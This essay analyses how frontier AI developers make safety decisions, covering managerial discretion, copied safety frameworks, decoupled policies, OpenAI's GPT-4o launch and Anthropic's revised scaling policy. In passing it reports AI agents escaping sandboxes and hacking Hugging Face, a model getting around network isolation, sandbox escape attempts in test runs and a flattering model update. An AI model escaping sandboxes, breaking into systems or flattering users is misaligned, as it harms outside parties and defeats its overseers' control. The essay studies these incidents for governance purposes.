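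*A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) argues that Jackson and Pettit's account does nothing importantly new to explain how the social sciences can be legitimate alongside physics, which is the problem it was designed to solve. That objection concerns whether a social structure is a cause in its own right, and someone who doubts that it is can still accept that another executive would have signed.

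*Atomism versus holism in social ontology* also separates the question of whether people act freely from the question of which level of explanation comes first, and argues that only the second matters much to social science. The distinction is useful here because an executive can be entirely free to refuse a release and still make no difference by refusing.

But even if both kinds of explanation can be true, they may not both be true in a given case. The structural explanation is true only if it holds whoever is in charge. *Structural Explanation in Social Theory* (2023) includes the claim "that every successful entrepreneur maximizes expected net revenue" among its examples of social facts, with the caveat "if they are facts". Alchian's argument is a good reason for that caution, since he thought a firm could survive on any positive profit.

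How much choice managers have also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Competition may make it nearly certain that a company will release a new model this year, but leave open whether it releases the model in March or May and which safeguards it adds.

### Where managers' freedom comes from

*Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews organisation theorists' own version of this dispute. In 1977, Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations are slow to change because staff can't easily move to different work, money is tied up in buildings and equipment, and outsiders expect the organisation to look legitimate. They later added that the most inertial organisations change their core features more slowly than their surroundings do. An industry may therefore change mainly because new organisations replace old ones.

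If that is right, a developer's early decisions could matter for a long time. Suppose its founders give a small safety team the right to delay releases, and the company builds its procedures around that right. Twenty years later, a chief executive who dislikes the arrangement might find it too disruptive to remove. The practice would look like a fixed feature of the company, even though the founders chose it.

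John Child argued in 1972 that those in control of an organisation have a "strategic choice". They can change its structure, choose its markets, and alter the standards they use to judge its performance. On this view, competition constrains managers, but they also help decide which competition they face. A developer that sells to banks must satisfy different customers from one that sells companionship to teenagers. Anthropic's computing contracts were also a strategic choice.

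In 1987, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to reconcile these positions with the idea of managerial discretion. They thought a manager's range of options depended on the industry, the organisation, and the manager's own character and power. Their framework is useful for examining a developer with large reserves, close rivals and uncertain risks.

Hambrick and Finkelstein expected managers to have more discretion in industries where products differ, the market is growing and demand is volatile. They expected less where a few companies dominate, regulation is heavy, or suppliers and customers are powerful. In 1995, Hambrick and Eric Abrahamson asked a panel of academics and analysts to rate how much discretion managers had in 17 industries. Wangrow and colleagues report that the ratings were higher in industries with fast growth and heavy spending on research or advertising, and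 lower in industries that needed a lot of capital. Regulation and volatile demand showed no relationship with discretion.

Frontier AI is growing fast and spends heavily on research, but it also needs enormous capital, so these findings give conflicting predictions about how much choice its managers have. Close rivals mostly restrict decisions that cause delay. A developer whose nearest rival is one month behind can lose its lead by delaying two months, but the rival hardly affects its choice between two tests that take a week each. We should therefore expect developers to vary more in the tests they choose than in how long they are willing to wait.

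**The organisation.** Managers have less freedom in large, old companies with settled routines, and in companies where powerful insiders benefit from existing arrangements. They have more when the company has organisational slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to survive, such as cash, unused borrowing capacity and staff with time to spare. Wangrow and colleagues mention Google as a company with abundant resources whose executives probably also face bureaucracy. Google DeepMind could therefore have more money behind it than Anthropic and still find it harder to change course.

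Slack helps only if managers can move it to a new use. Cash can pay for a delay, but a data centre on a long lease helps only if the company finds another use for the chips. Anthropic's reserves look very large compared with a delay that costs $3 billion, but much smaller compared with its computing contracts, which may eventually cost more than $100 billion a year. Having slack also doesn't determine how managers will use it. The same cash could pay for two more months of testing or a larger training run.

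**The manager.** Hambrick and Finkelstein included personal traits such as tolerance for ambiguity and locus of control, a psychologist's term for how far people believe that events depend on their own actions. An executive who believes that someone else will build a dangerous model anyway may never consider a delay or an agreement with a rival. Another person in the same post may think of both. (How a company's business influences such beliefs is a separate question.)

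However, having more options doesn't make an executive more careful. Danny Miller and colleagues interviewed executives at 33 firms in 1982 and found that those who felt in control of events innovated more and took greater risks. In the large firms, feeling in control was linked only to being more proactive. An AI executive confident of shaping the future might use that freedom to halt a training run or to risk the company on a bigger one.

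How much choice a manager has also depends on their power inside the company. In a study by Timothy Quigley and Hambrick, new chief executives sold fewer businesses, moved fewer resources and replaced fewer senior colleagues when their predecessor stayed on as chair of the board. A change of chief executive can therefore be a poor test of whether leaders matter. If safety policy doesn't change under a new chief executive, that may only be because the old one still has control as chair.

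There is little evidence for the framework as a whole. Of the 45 studies that Wangrow and colleagues reviewed, only four tested what gives managers discretion, and two of those relied on surveys of how much discretion people thought they had. One of the two surveyed business students in a simulation of the food industry. The framework can help identify possible limits on a manager, but nobody can use it to calculate how much freedom an AI executive has.

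### A delay decision with invented numbers

A calculation shows how the same market can leave managers a choice in one case and remove it in another. **All the numbers are invented.** A developer has finished a model and can release it now or spend two more months on tests and safeguards. The delay would cost $3 billion in lost business. A serious incident would cost the company $60 billion in damages, lost customers and other harm. We'll assume at first that managers care only about the company's average financial result.

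The delay pays if it reduces the chance of an incident by more than 5 percentage points ($3 billion ÷ $60 billion). If it cut the chance from 12% to 7%, the company would break even.

Staff estimates of the reduction range from 1 to 15 points. A manager who finds the 2-point estimate most convincing expects the delay to save $1.2 billion and cost $3 billion, so she releases the model. Another who believes the 10-point estimate expects the delay to save $6 billion, so he waits. Both want to maximize profit and have the same rivals, finances and reports, so they disagree only about how much the delay would reduce the risk.

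Now suppose an incident would also do $300 billion of harm to people outside the company. A manager who gives this harm a tenth of the weight of the company's own losses adds $30 billion to the $60 billion, which lowers the threshold to 3.3 points. This changes the decision only for managers whose estimates are between 3.3 and 5 points. With an estimate of 4, for example, the delay saves the company $2.4 billion, which isn't enough to justify it. Counting a tenth of the outside harm raises the benefit to $3.6 billion, which is enough to justify the delay.

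The table gives the reduction in risk that would justify a delay, depending on what the delay costs and which losses the manager counts.

| Losses the manager counts | Delay costs $3 billion | Delay costs $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own losses ($60 billion) | 5 points | 50 points |
| Those plus a tenth of the harm to others ($90 billion) | 3.3 points | 33.3 points |
| Those plus all the harm to others ($360 billion) | 0.8 points | 8.3 points |

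If the delay costs $30 billion, a profit-seeking manager needs a reduction of more than 50 points to justify it. The highest estimate is 15, so every such manager releases the model. Replacing one with another doesn't change the decision, and neither does giving a tenth of the weight to outside harm. Managers also have no choice when the delay costs $3 billion and they count harm to others in full, because even the lowest staff estimate then justifies waiting.

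Managers disagree again if the delay costs $30 billion and they count all the harm. A manager who believed the 10-point estimate would want to wait, even though waiting would save the company only $6 billion and so leave it $24 billion worse off on average. Whether she could choose the delay depends on her power and the company's slack. With $40 billion in uncommitted reserves, the company could pay for one such delay, or for 13 that cost $3 billion each. A manager can therefore still have alternatives well after the profitable ones have run out.

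How much business a developer loses by delaying a release depends largely on its rivals. If one of them has a similar model ready, a two-month delay may be enough to lose major customers. If the law requires every developer to spend those two months testing, customers can't avoid the wait by switching. Such a rule prevents immediate release, but it may also allow a company that wants a third month to take it without losing too much business. Regulation can thus give managers choices as well as take them away, which may be one reason Hambrick and Abrahamson found no simple relationship between regulation and discretion.

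Managers can choose whether to decide by the average result. A cautious manager with a 4-point estimate might accept a certain loss of $3 billion to reduce the chance of losing $60 billion, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. This is Alchian's point about overlapping outcomes, and it means two profit-seeking managers who agree about the risk could decide differently. The limit on what a company can lose weakens the financial case for caution. If the developer had only $40 billion to lose, the threshold would rise from 5 points to 7.5.

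The managers in this example have a choice partly because the staff estimates are uncertain. If better tests narrowed the estimates to between 6 and 15 points, every manager who cared only about the company's average result would accept the $3 billion delay. If the tests narrowed them to between 1 and 4, all of those managers would release without the delay. Managers also decide how much to spend on testing, so they partly control how much room for judgement they have.

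An observer who sees only an early release can't tell whether the manager thought the risk was small or thought it was large but found the delay too expensive. A better test would have changed the decision in the first case. In the second, only a cheaper delay or more concern for people outside the company would have changed it.

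## How do organisations turn outside pressure into safety policy?

The manager in that calculation weighed the cost of a delay against the risk of an incident alone. In a real company, different people worry about each. Sales staff hear from customers who want the new model, while safety staff look at unfinished tests. The company's conduct depends partly on how it handles their disagreement. Organisation theorists have studied this process since the 1960s, and their work helps explain how rivals, regulators and critics affect what a developer's staff do day to day.

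### A launch date against a test schedule

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a company as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and suppliers rather than an entity with a single goal. These members want different things and bargain over both money and policy. A company can keep a member in the coalition partly by promising to behave in a certain way. For example, an AI developer that gives its researchers a say over releases may recruit people who wouldn't have come for the salary alone.

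These bargains rarely settle which goal matters most. Cyert and March thought companies mostly live with the conflict. Each department works on its own part of the problem, and managers accept an option that meets a minimum standard for every goal without looking for the best one. They also attend to goals in turn. A factory might keep production steady one month to please its production staff and rush special orders the next to please customers, without ever deciding how to trade one goal off against the other.

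Companies search for new methods mainly when results fall below a target, and they look first for solutions close to the problem and to what they already do. They base the target on their own past results and those of similar companies. A developer that aims to be at least as careful as its rivals will therefore notice nothing wrong if the whole industry becomes careless.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then its leading model, on 13 May 2024, five months after publishing the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance, that some safety staff felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the testing took one week, which was enough to complete the tests but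 wasn't the best way to do them, and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing took nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May.

This sequence fits Cyert and March's theory well. OpenAI set the date first, fitted the tests into the time left, took "enough" as the standard, and started rethinking afterwards. But a simpler explanation is that OpenAI's leaders cared more about the launch than about the tests. We can't tell from one release which explanation is right. If the leaders ranked launches first, they should cut tests short every time the two conflict, whereas if they attended to the two goals in turn, they should sometimes delay launches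 for tests, probably after something has gone wrong.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "off". OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call", as CNBC reported. By November 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledging that its new requirements slowed releases.

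OpenAI's 2025 framework also contains a solution close to existing practice, as Cyert and March would expect. OpenAI noted that it could now release better models more often, and concluded that it needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every covered model goes through automated tests, while slower work such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming happens periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. Automation may let staff test more thoroughly in the same amount of time, but OpenAI still adapted its tests to the pace of its releases instead of slowing the releases.

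### Why the frameworks look alike

Cyert and March explain how a company handles outside pressure. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why companies in the same field respond to it so similarly. They called this growing similarity isomorphism and described three causes. Governments and other powerful organisations can require a practice, formally or informally (coercion). Companies that don't know what works can copy others that seem successful (imitation). People with the same training and professional networks can carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to another (professional norms). All three may contribute to a single policy.

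Frontier safety frameworks spread quickly enough to be a useful test of how outside pressure becomes policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the weeks around the Paris deadline, and xAI published a draft. METR counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025.

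The rush before the Paris summit suggests informal coercion, since nobody could fine a company for missing the deadline but governments could embarrass it. The Seoul commitments can't explain the three earlier frameworks, but those companies were also under government pressure. OpenAI described its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as one more way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, which the White House had brokered.

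The effects of formal coercion are easier to see. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets its threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the threshold in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The lower threshold closely follows California's law, and the same document's four risk categories match those in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had no obvious reason of its own to define severe harm so differently in the two frameworks.

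Similarities between developers' policies suggest imitation only if a shared problem wouldn't have produced them anyway. Two developers worried about biological weapons will both test for biological skills, whether or not either has read the other's policy, but they're much less likely to come up with the same kinds of reports independently. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Copying may extend beyond these frameworks. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted the resemblance to the written "constitution" Anthropic uses to train Claude. But the resemblance was CNA's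 only evidence, and the two companies may have reached similar ideas separately.

Professional norms probably mattered most at the start. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, and METR's researchers have worked with several of the companies that adopted them. The people who wrote the early frameworks belonged to a small community that agreed on which dangers to measure. That community's influence also limited what the policies covered. If few of its members had worked in nuclear power or aviation, we should expect the policies to include detailed tests of what models can do and much less about shift handovers, backup systems and human error.

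The three explanations therefore apply to different periods. A small research community came up with the idea of these frameworks, companies then adopted them by imitating each other and to meet the Seoul deadline, and laws have begun to standardise them. A company's reasons for adopting a framework don't show how carefully it follows it, since it may later find a policy it copied to satisfy critics useful, or one it invented out of conviction too expensive.

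### Permission to relax when rivals do

Several of the frameworks also let a developer do less on safety if its competitors do less, a similarity that critics view less favourably. The clause on careless rivals in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers only the type of capability concerned, and requires OpenAI to share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the rival.

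The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. This includes rivals' models and any public evidence about how well rivals protect them. OpenAI doesn't attach the clause's conditions to this step, so a careless competitor could influence the group's advice without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered a requirement.

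OpenAI protected one part of its policy from this kind of drift. It measures a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model can't make OpenAI's look harmless by comparison. Meta's 2025 framework did nearly the opposite, placing a model over the most serious threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model therefore didn't meet that threshold if a competitor's could do the same. In Google DeepMind's framework of the same month, Google said more generally that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

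These provisions differ so much in wording and scope that the companies are unlikely to have copied one another. More likely, each company faced the pressure described in the race model, and could also argue that its own safeguards make the world little safer if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, but its weakness is that every developer can make it. If five companies each relax their safeguards because the others' models have already raised the baseline, total risk may rise a great deal while no company admits to having added much.

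OpenAI's conditions guard against this to some extent, since the company must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, even if only slightly. The requirement to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done may restrain it more. When OpenAI described its own pause in training, it said it hadn't known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom. A developer that can't see its rivals' safeguards can't honestly use this clause unless a disaster, a leak or an audit reveals them. Better information about rivals would make the clause easier to use, but it would also make a binding agreement between them easier to enforce.

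### Paper policies and working ones

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt a structure because outsiders expect it, then keep their daily work separate from it. They called this decoupling. It lets an organisation look responsible without making its staff follow rules that hinder their work, and it is easiest to sustain when nobody inspects the work closely. A manager may take part in good faith, assuming that another department is carrying out the policy.

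*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes two ways a policy can fail. In policy–practice decoupling, staff don't follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but it does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell expected the second to become more common as regulators and the public demanded more proof of compliance, because a company can more easily prove that it held a training course than that the course prevented accidents.

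Press reports suggest that practice fell short of policy at two AI developers, permanently at OpenAI and for a few weeks at Google. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but Fortune reported the next year that the team never received that share. CNBC reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and left it for weeks without a model card, the document that describes a model's workings, limits and dangers.

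The Hugging Face breach looks more like a failure of means. OpenAI followed its procedures by putting its agents in a sandbox, but they got out. It later wrote that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Its 2025 framework had already warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But the framework classed the ability to act alone over long periods, which makes such a model more dangerous, as a subject for research and gave it no threshold of its own. At least some OpenAI staff therefore understood the problem better than the policy's requirements suggest.

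Some policies are too vague for anyone to catch a company breaking them. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the 2025 version didn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so outsiders can learn very little from a clean record of compliance.

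To judge a policy, we need evidence that would look different if the policy were only ceremonial.

| What to check | Policy that exists on paper | Policy that staff follow but that doesn't work | Working policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test runs late | The launch date stays and the test shrinks | The launch waits | The launch waits |
| A test gives a bad result | Managers release the model anyway | Managers add safeguards that miss the main danger | Managers add safeguards that reduce the danger |
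| The company promised staff or computing power | The team doesn't receive it | The team receives it | The team receives it |
| Investigators trace an accident | Staff skipped a required step | Staff took every required step | Such accidents are rarer or less severe than they would otherwise be |

Outsiders can see very little of how AI developers turn outside pressure into safety policy. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to governance records, figures on how a company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. They also want a fresh review after a serious incident or a new release, because an audit can go out of date within days. Records of how computing power was used would be especially useful because a company can't fake having given a team thousands of chips, whereas it can write a sincere-looking policy with little effort.

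OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some of the best evidence that its safety policy affects its work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, before OpenAI had finished deciding whether Astra was at the Critical level, it paused activities involving the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff would be unable to proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

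But the pause followed the breach at Hugging Face, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the policy and how much to the breach. OpenAI said the breach wasn't its only reason, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There is also reason to doubt how well the policy had worked before the pause. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, weeks before it placed Astra at that level.

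### How warnings become normal

A company may also keep following its rules while its idea of an acceptable risk slowly changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986, rubber O-ring seals failed in a joint of one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan concluded from the records that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was an acceptable risk. The usual explanation had been that they knew the danger but launched anyway because of budget and schedule pressure.

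The joint's designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the seals, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, found a cause, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. When damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, and each increase seemed small. Engineers came to expect a result that had once contradicted the design, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

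Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, thought commercial and political pressure had influenced it indirectly. After years of tight budgets and schedules, engineers regarded compromises as part of the job, so nobody had to order them to take a particular risk. NASA had also divided the information among its offices and a contractor, which made the whole pattern difficult to see. On the night before the launch, the contractor's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't quantify their worry in the way NASA's procedures required, and after NASA managers challenged them, the contractor's managers reversed the advice.

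The April 2025 release of the flattering GPT-4o update partly resembles that night. OpenAI had favourable results from users, while the doubtful testers had mainly a sense that something was wrong, and the company went with the results. This suggests that a developer with many automated tests might discount a warning that nobody has quantified. The release isn't yet normalisation, which requires a series of decisions in which people accept more and more.

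Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Publishing the figure could be a sign of vigilance, and one figure can't show a trend. It would be worrying if Anthropic accepted 2% in the next model because it was close to 1.5%, and then 3% because it was close to 2%, without ever explaining why any of these rates was safe. Such gradual increases would be easy to miss as they happened. A developer can make them harder to accept by writing down its limit in advance, along with the evidence that would justify changing it.

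Vaughan's theory is easy to overuse because, after an accident, investigators can pick out the warnings that mattered from thousands of anomalies that came to nothing. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 also counts against a simple account of normalisation, because the company stopped training over a much smaller event than the Hugging Face breach. But the model involved got around its network isolation only a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls.

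### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He argued that people should look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture, so he was partly judging rules he had written himself.

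David Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called it trial and error and granted that the company had thrived by it. But he wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he told NPR that the approach had worked well for chatbots. A chatbot's bad answer usually does limited damage before staff correct it, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers has already done the harm by the time they find out.

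He blamed the habits of people who had "succeeded through their extreme confidence", as Mint quoted him, and so assumed they could solve problems as they arose. He thought laboratories should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup systems that one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He thought developers also needed new science before building much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model will behave well when unobserved.

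OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It also pointed to more work with outside evaluators and to monitoring that catches bad behaviour earlier in training. The pauses are real, so this fairly answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down. It is a weaker reply to Robinson's main point, because pausing after an incident and then improving the safeguards is still trial and error, even if the company does it conscientiously.

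Several people who know OpenAI well joined the argument, and Mowshowitz collected their replies in his newsletter, thezvi. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson that AI hadn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a huge success and argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through the same process. Miles Brundage, a former employee who regrets helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment", distinguished two meanings of it. He argued that developers should release systems to learn what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a system with known flaws speeds up the release without teaching them anything.

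Brundage's distinction is helpful because outsiders could apply it to particular cases. If a developer's records show that staff knew of a flaw before release, the company can't defend the release as a way of discovering it. Defenders of the April 2025 update would have to show that the testers' doubts were too vague to count as knowledge.

Robinson's position is compatible with regulation. He told NPR that governments could make backup systems an expectation, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* interprets his basic argument in a later interview as being that regulation is necessary. Aviation's careful habits developed alongside inspections and accident investigations, so choosing between culture and rules is probably unnecessary. But OpenAI already had a framework with thresholds, reports and an advisory group, and Robinson knew it as well as anyone. His experience is good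 evidence that such rules don't produce careful work by themselves. It is weaker evidence about the engineering, since he mainly led the people who documented the models.

### Is culture a cause of its own?

OpenAI's culture may explain why its safeguards failed, but the culture itself also needs explaining. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, as saying that it had risen "out of super-hyper-growth" and out of the company's importance to a historic trend. On this view, culture is how people inside a company experience commercial pressure, and any company that grew as fast would have developed a similar one. This account fits CNBC's 2025 interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, who described shorter timelines and a shift from research to products at Meta and Google as well.

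Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). Robinson made a similar criticism two years later. The complaint may have persisted because OpenAI's habits lasted, or because the same incentives kept producing them.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps a little. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic has worked harder on its safety culture and that this shows in conversations with its technical staff, but he still finds the culture inadequate. The Free Press Journal noted that Anthropic also discovered its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. A fault peculiar to OpenAI can't explain failures at both companies. Either the industry shares a culture, or it shares incentives or technical problems that no culture can overcome, and it is very hard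 to tell which from outside.

Robinson's remark about his colleagues' experience is more telling. Hiring a few dozen safety engineers from airlines and nuclear plants would cost a frontier developer very little compared with stopping a training run, and it wouldn't give competitors weeks of advantage. If OpenAI really hadn't hired such people, its habit of relying on people much like those already there explains this better than competition does. A sceptic could reply that a company in a hurry has reason not to ask for these engineers' advice, because following it would slow the company down. That would be easier to believe if OpenAI had considered hiring them and decided against it, but Robinson's account suggests that the idea seldom came up.

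Culture seems to be partly a product of incentives and earlier choices, but it can outlast them. OpenAI learned to release products and fix problems afterwards when those products were chatbots and most mistakes were recoverable. Its leaders chose that method, investors and customers rewarded it, and the company hired and promoted people who were good at it. By 2026, the products had changed faster than the method. As a result, culture has an effect that we couldn't predict from the company's current commercial position or its current leaders' values.

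Executives are still responsible, because they have more power than anyone else to change what a company rewards. But even a new chief executive with better intentions might see little improvement for a year or two. We could learn more by watching whether the controls OpenAI introduced after July 2026 last once the breach is no longer news and a rival is about to launch. If a late test still delays a release then, the company's habits will have changed, but if OpenAI shortens the test to meet the release date, as staff said it did in 2024, the new rules will have had little effect on its priorities.

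## Who wrote, and then rewrote, Anthropic's commitment to pause?

A company can avoid being constrained by its safety rules, without breaking them, by changing them in time. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing this in February 2026, when it withdrew a commitment to stop training models that it couldn't make safe. Anthropic answers that it would have helped nobody by pausing alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has explained his own reasons at length, and some of them differ from the company's.

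### The policy of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on an idea from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the group now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A chess program belonged at level 1 because it couldn't cause a catastrophe. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't yet add much risk.

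A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined the tests for level 4, but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

Some safeguards applied as soon as a model existed, because a thief could misuse it even if Anthropic never released it. At level 3, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model, and expensive for governments to do so. Other safeguards covered the model's use. Leading experts would have to spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from the model without succeeding.

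Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and whenever its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, training had to stop.

The pause was therefore a consequence of the other rules. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause" training or delay releases whenever its models outgrew its safeguards. In its announcement, it said that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. Anthropic also expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop, although "implies" and "implicitly" may sound tentative. *Anthropic's RSP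 v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic committed to ignoring other companies' language models when it measured how much danger its own model added. It reasoned that it wasn't acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk."

The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It described one kind of emergency in which it might loosen the rules substantially, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would hardly have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its case in public.

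### Smaller changes along the way

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the rewrite. In October 2024, after a year under the first version, it admitted in its public log that it had broken the letter of the rules in a few places (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal danger, and it extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define each new level's tests before building models at the level below.

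Anthropic made the third revision in May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards. Until then, the security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign government. The revision extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little risk compared with the many users who might find a way around its safeguards.

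That argument is plausible, but Anthropic adopted it just as the standard was about to apply, so we can't tell whether the company would have paused to meet the stricter standard. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had.

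These changes left the central promise in place. After the May revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It separately listed what Anthropic planned to do whatever its rivals did.

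The difference is largest for models that could do the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, not even users backed by powerful governments or the developer's own chief executive. Its own plans are more modest and include experimental security projects, keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for problems, and regular tests of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

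| | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **The safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready** | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Executives decide whether to go ahead and explain the risks, but must delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| **Rivals' models are just as dangerous** | Anthropic can't use this as a reason to go ahead | Anthropic can, but if this plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve |
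| **Goals for safety work** | Requirements for training or releasing the next level of model | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can change |
| **Information for the public** | Test results after a release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic sets out its public goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company had missed it. Its Risk Reports cover all the models it has released, plus internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In them, Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must acknowledge a serious danger even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it both covers a model that could make two years of AI progress, at the recent rate, happen in one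 and leaves important information out of the public version.

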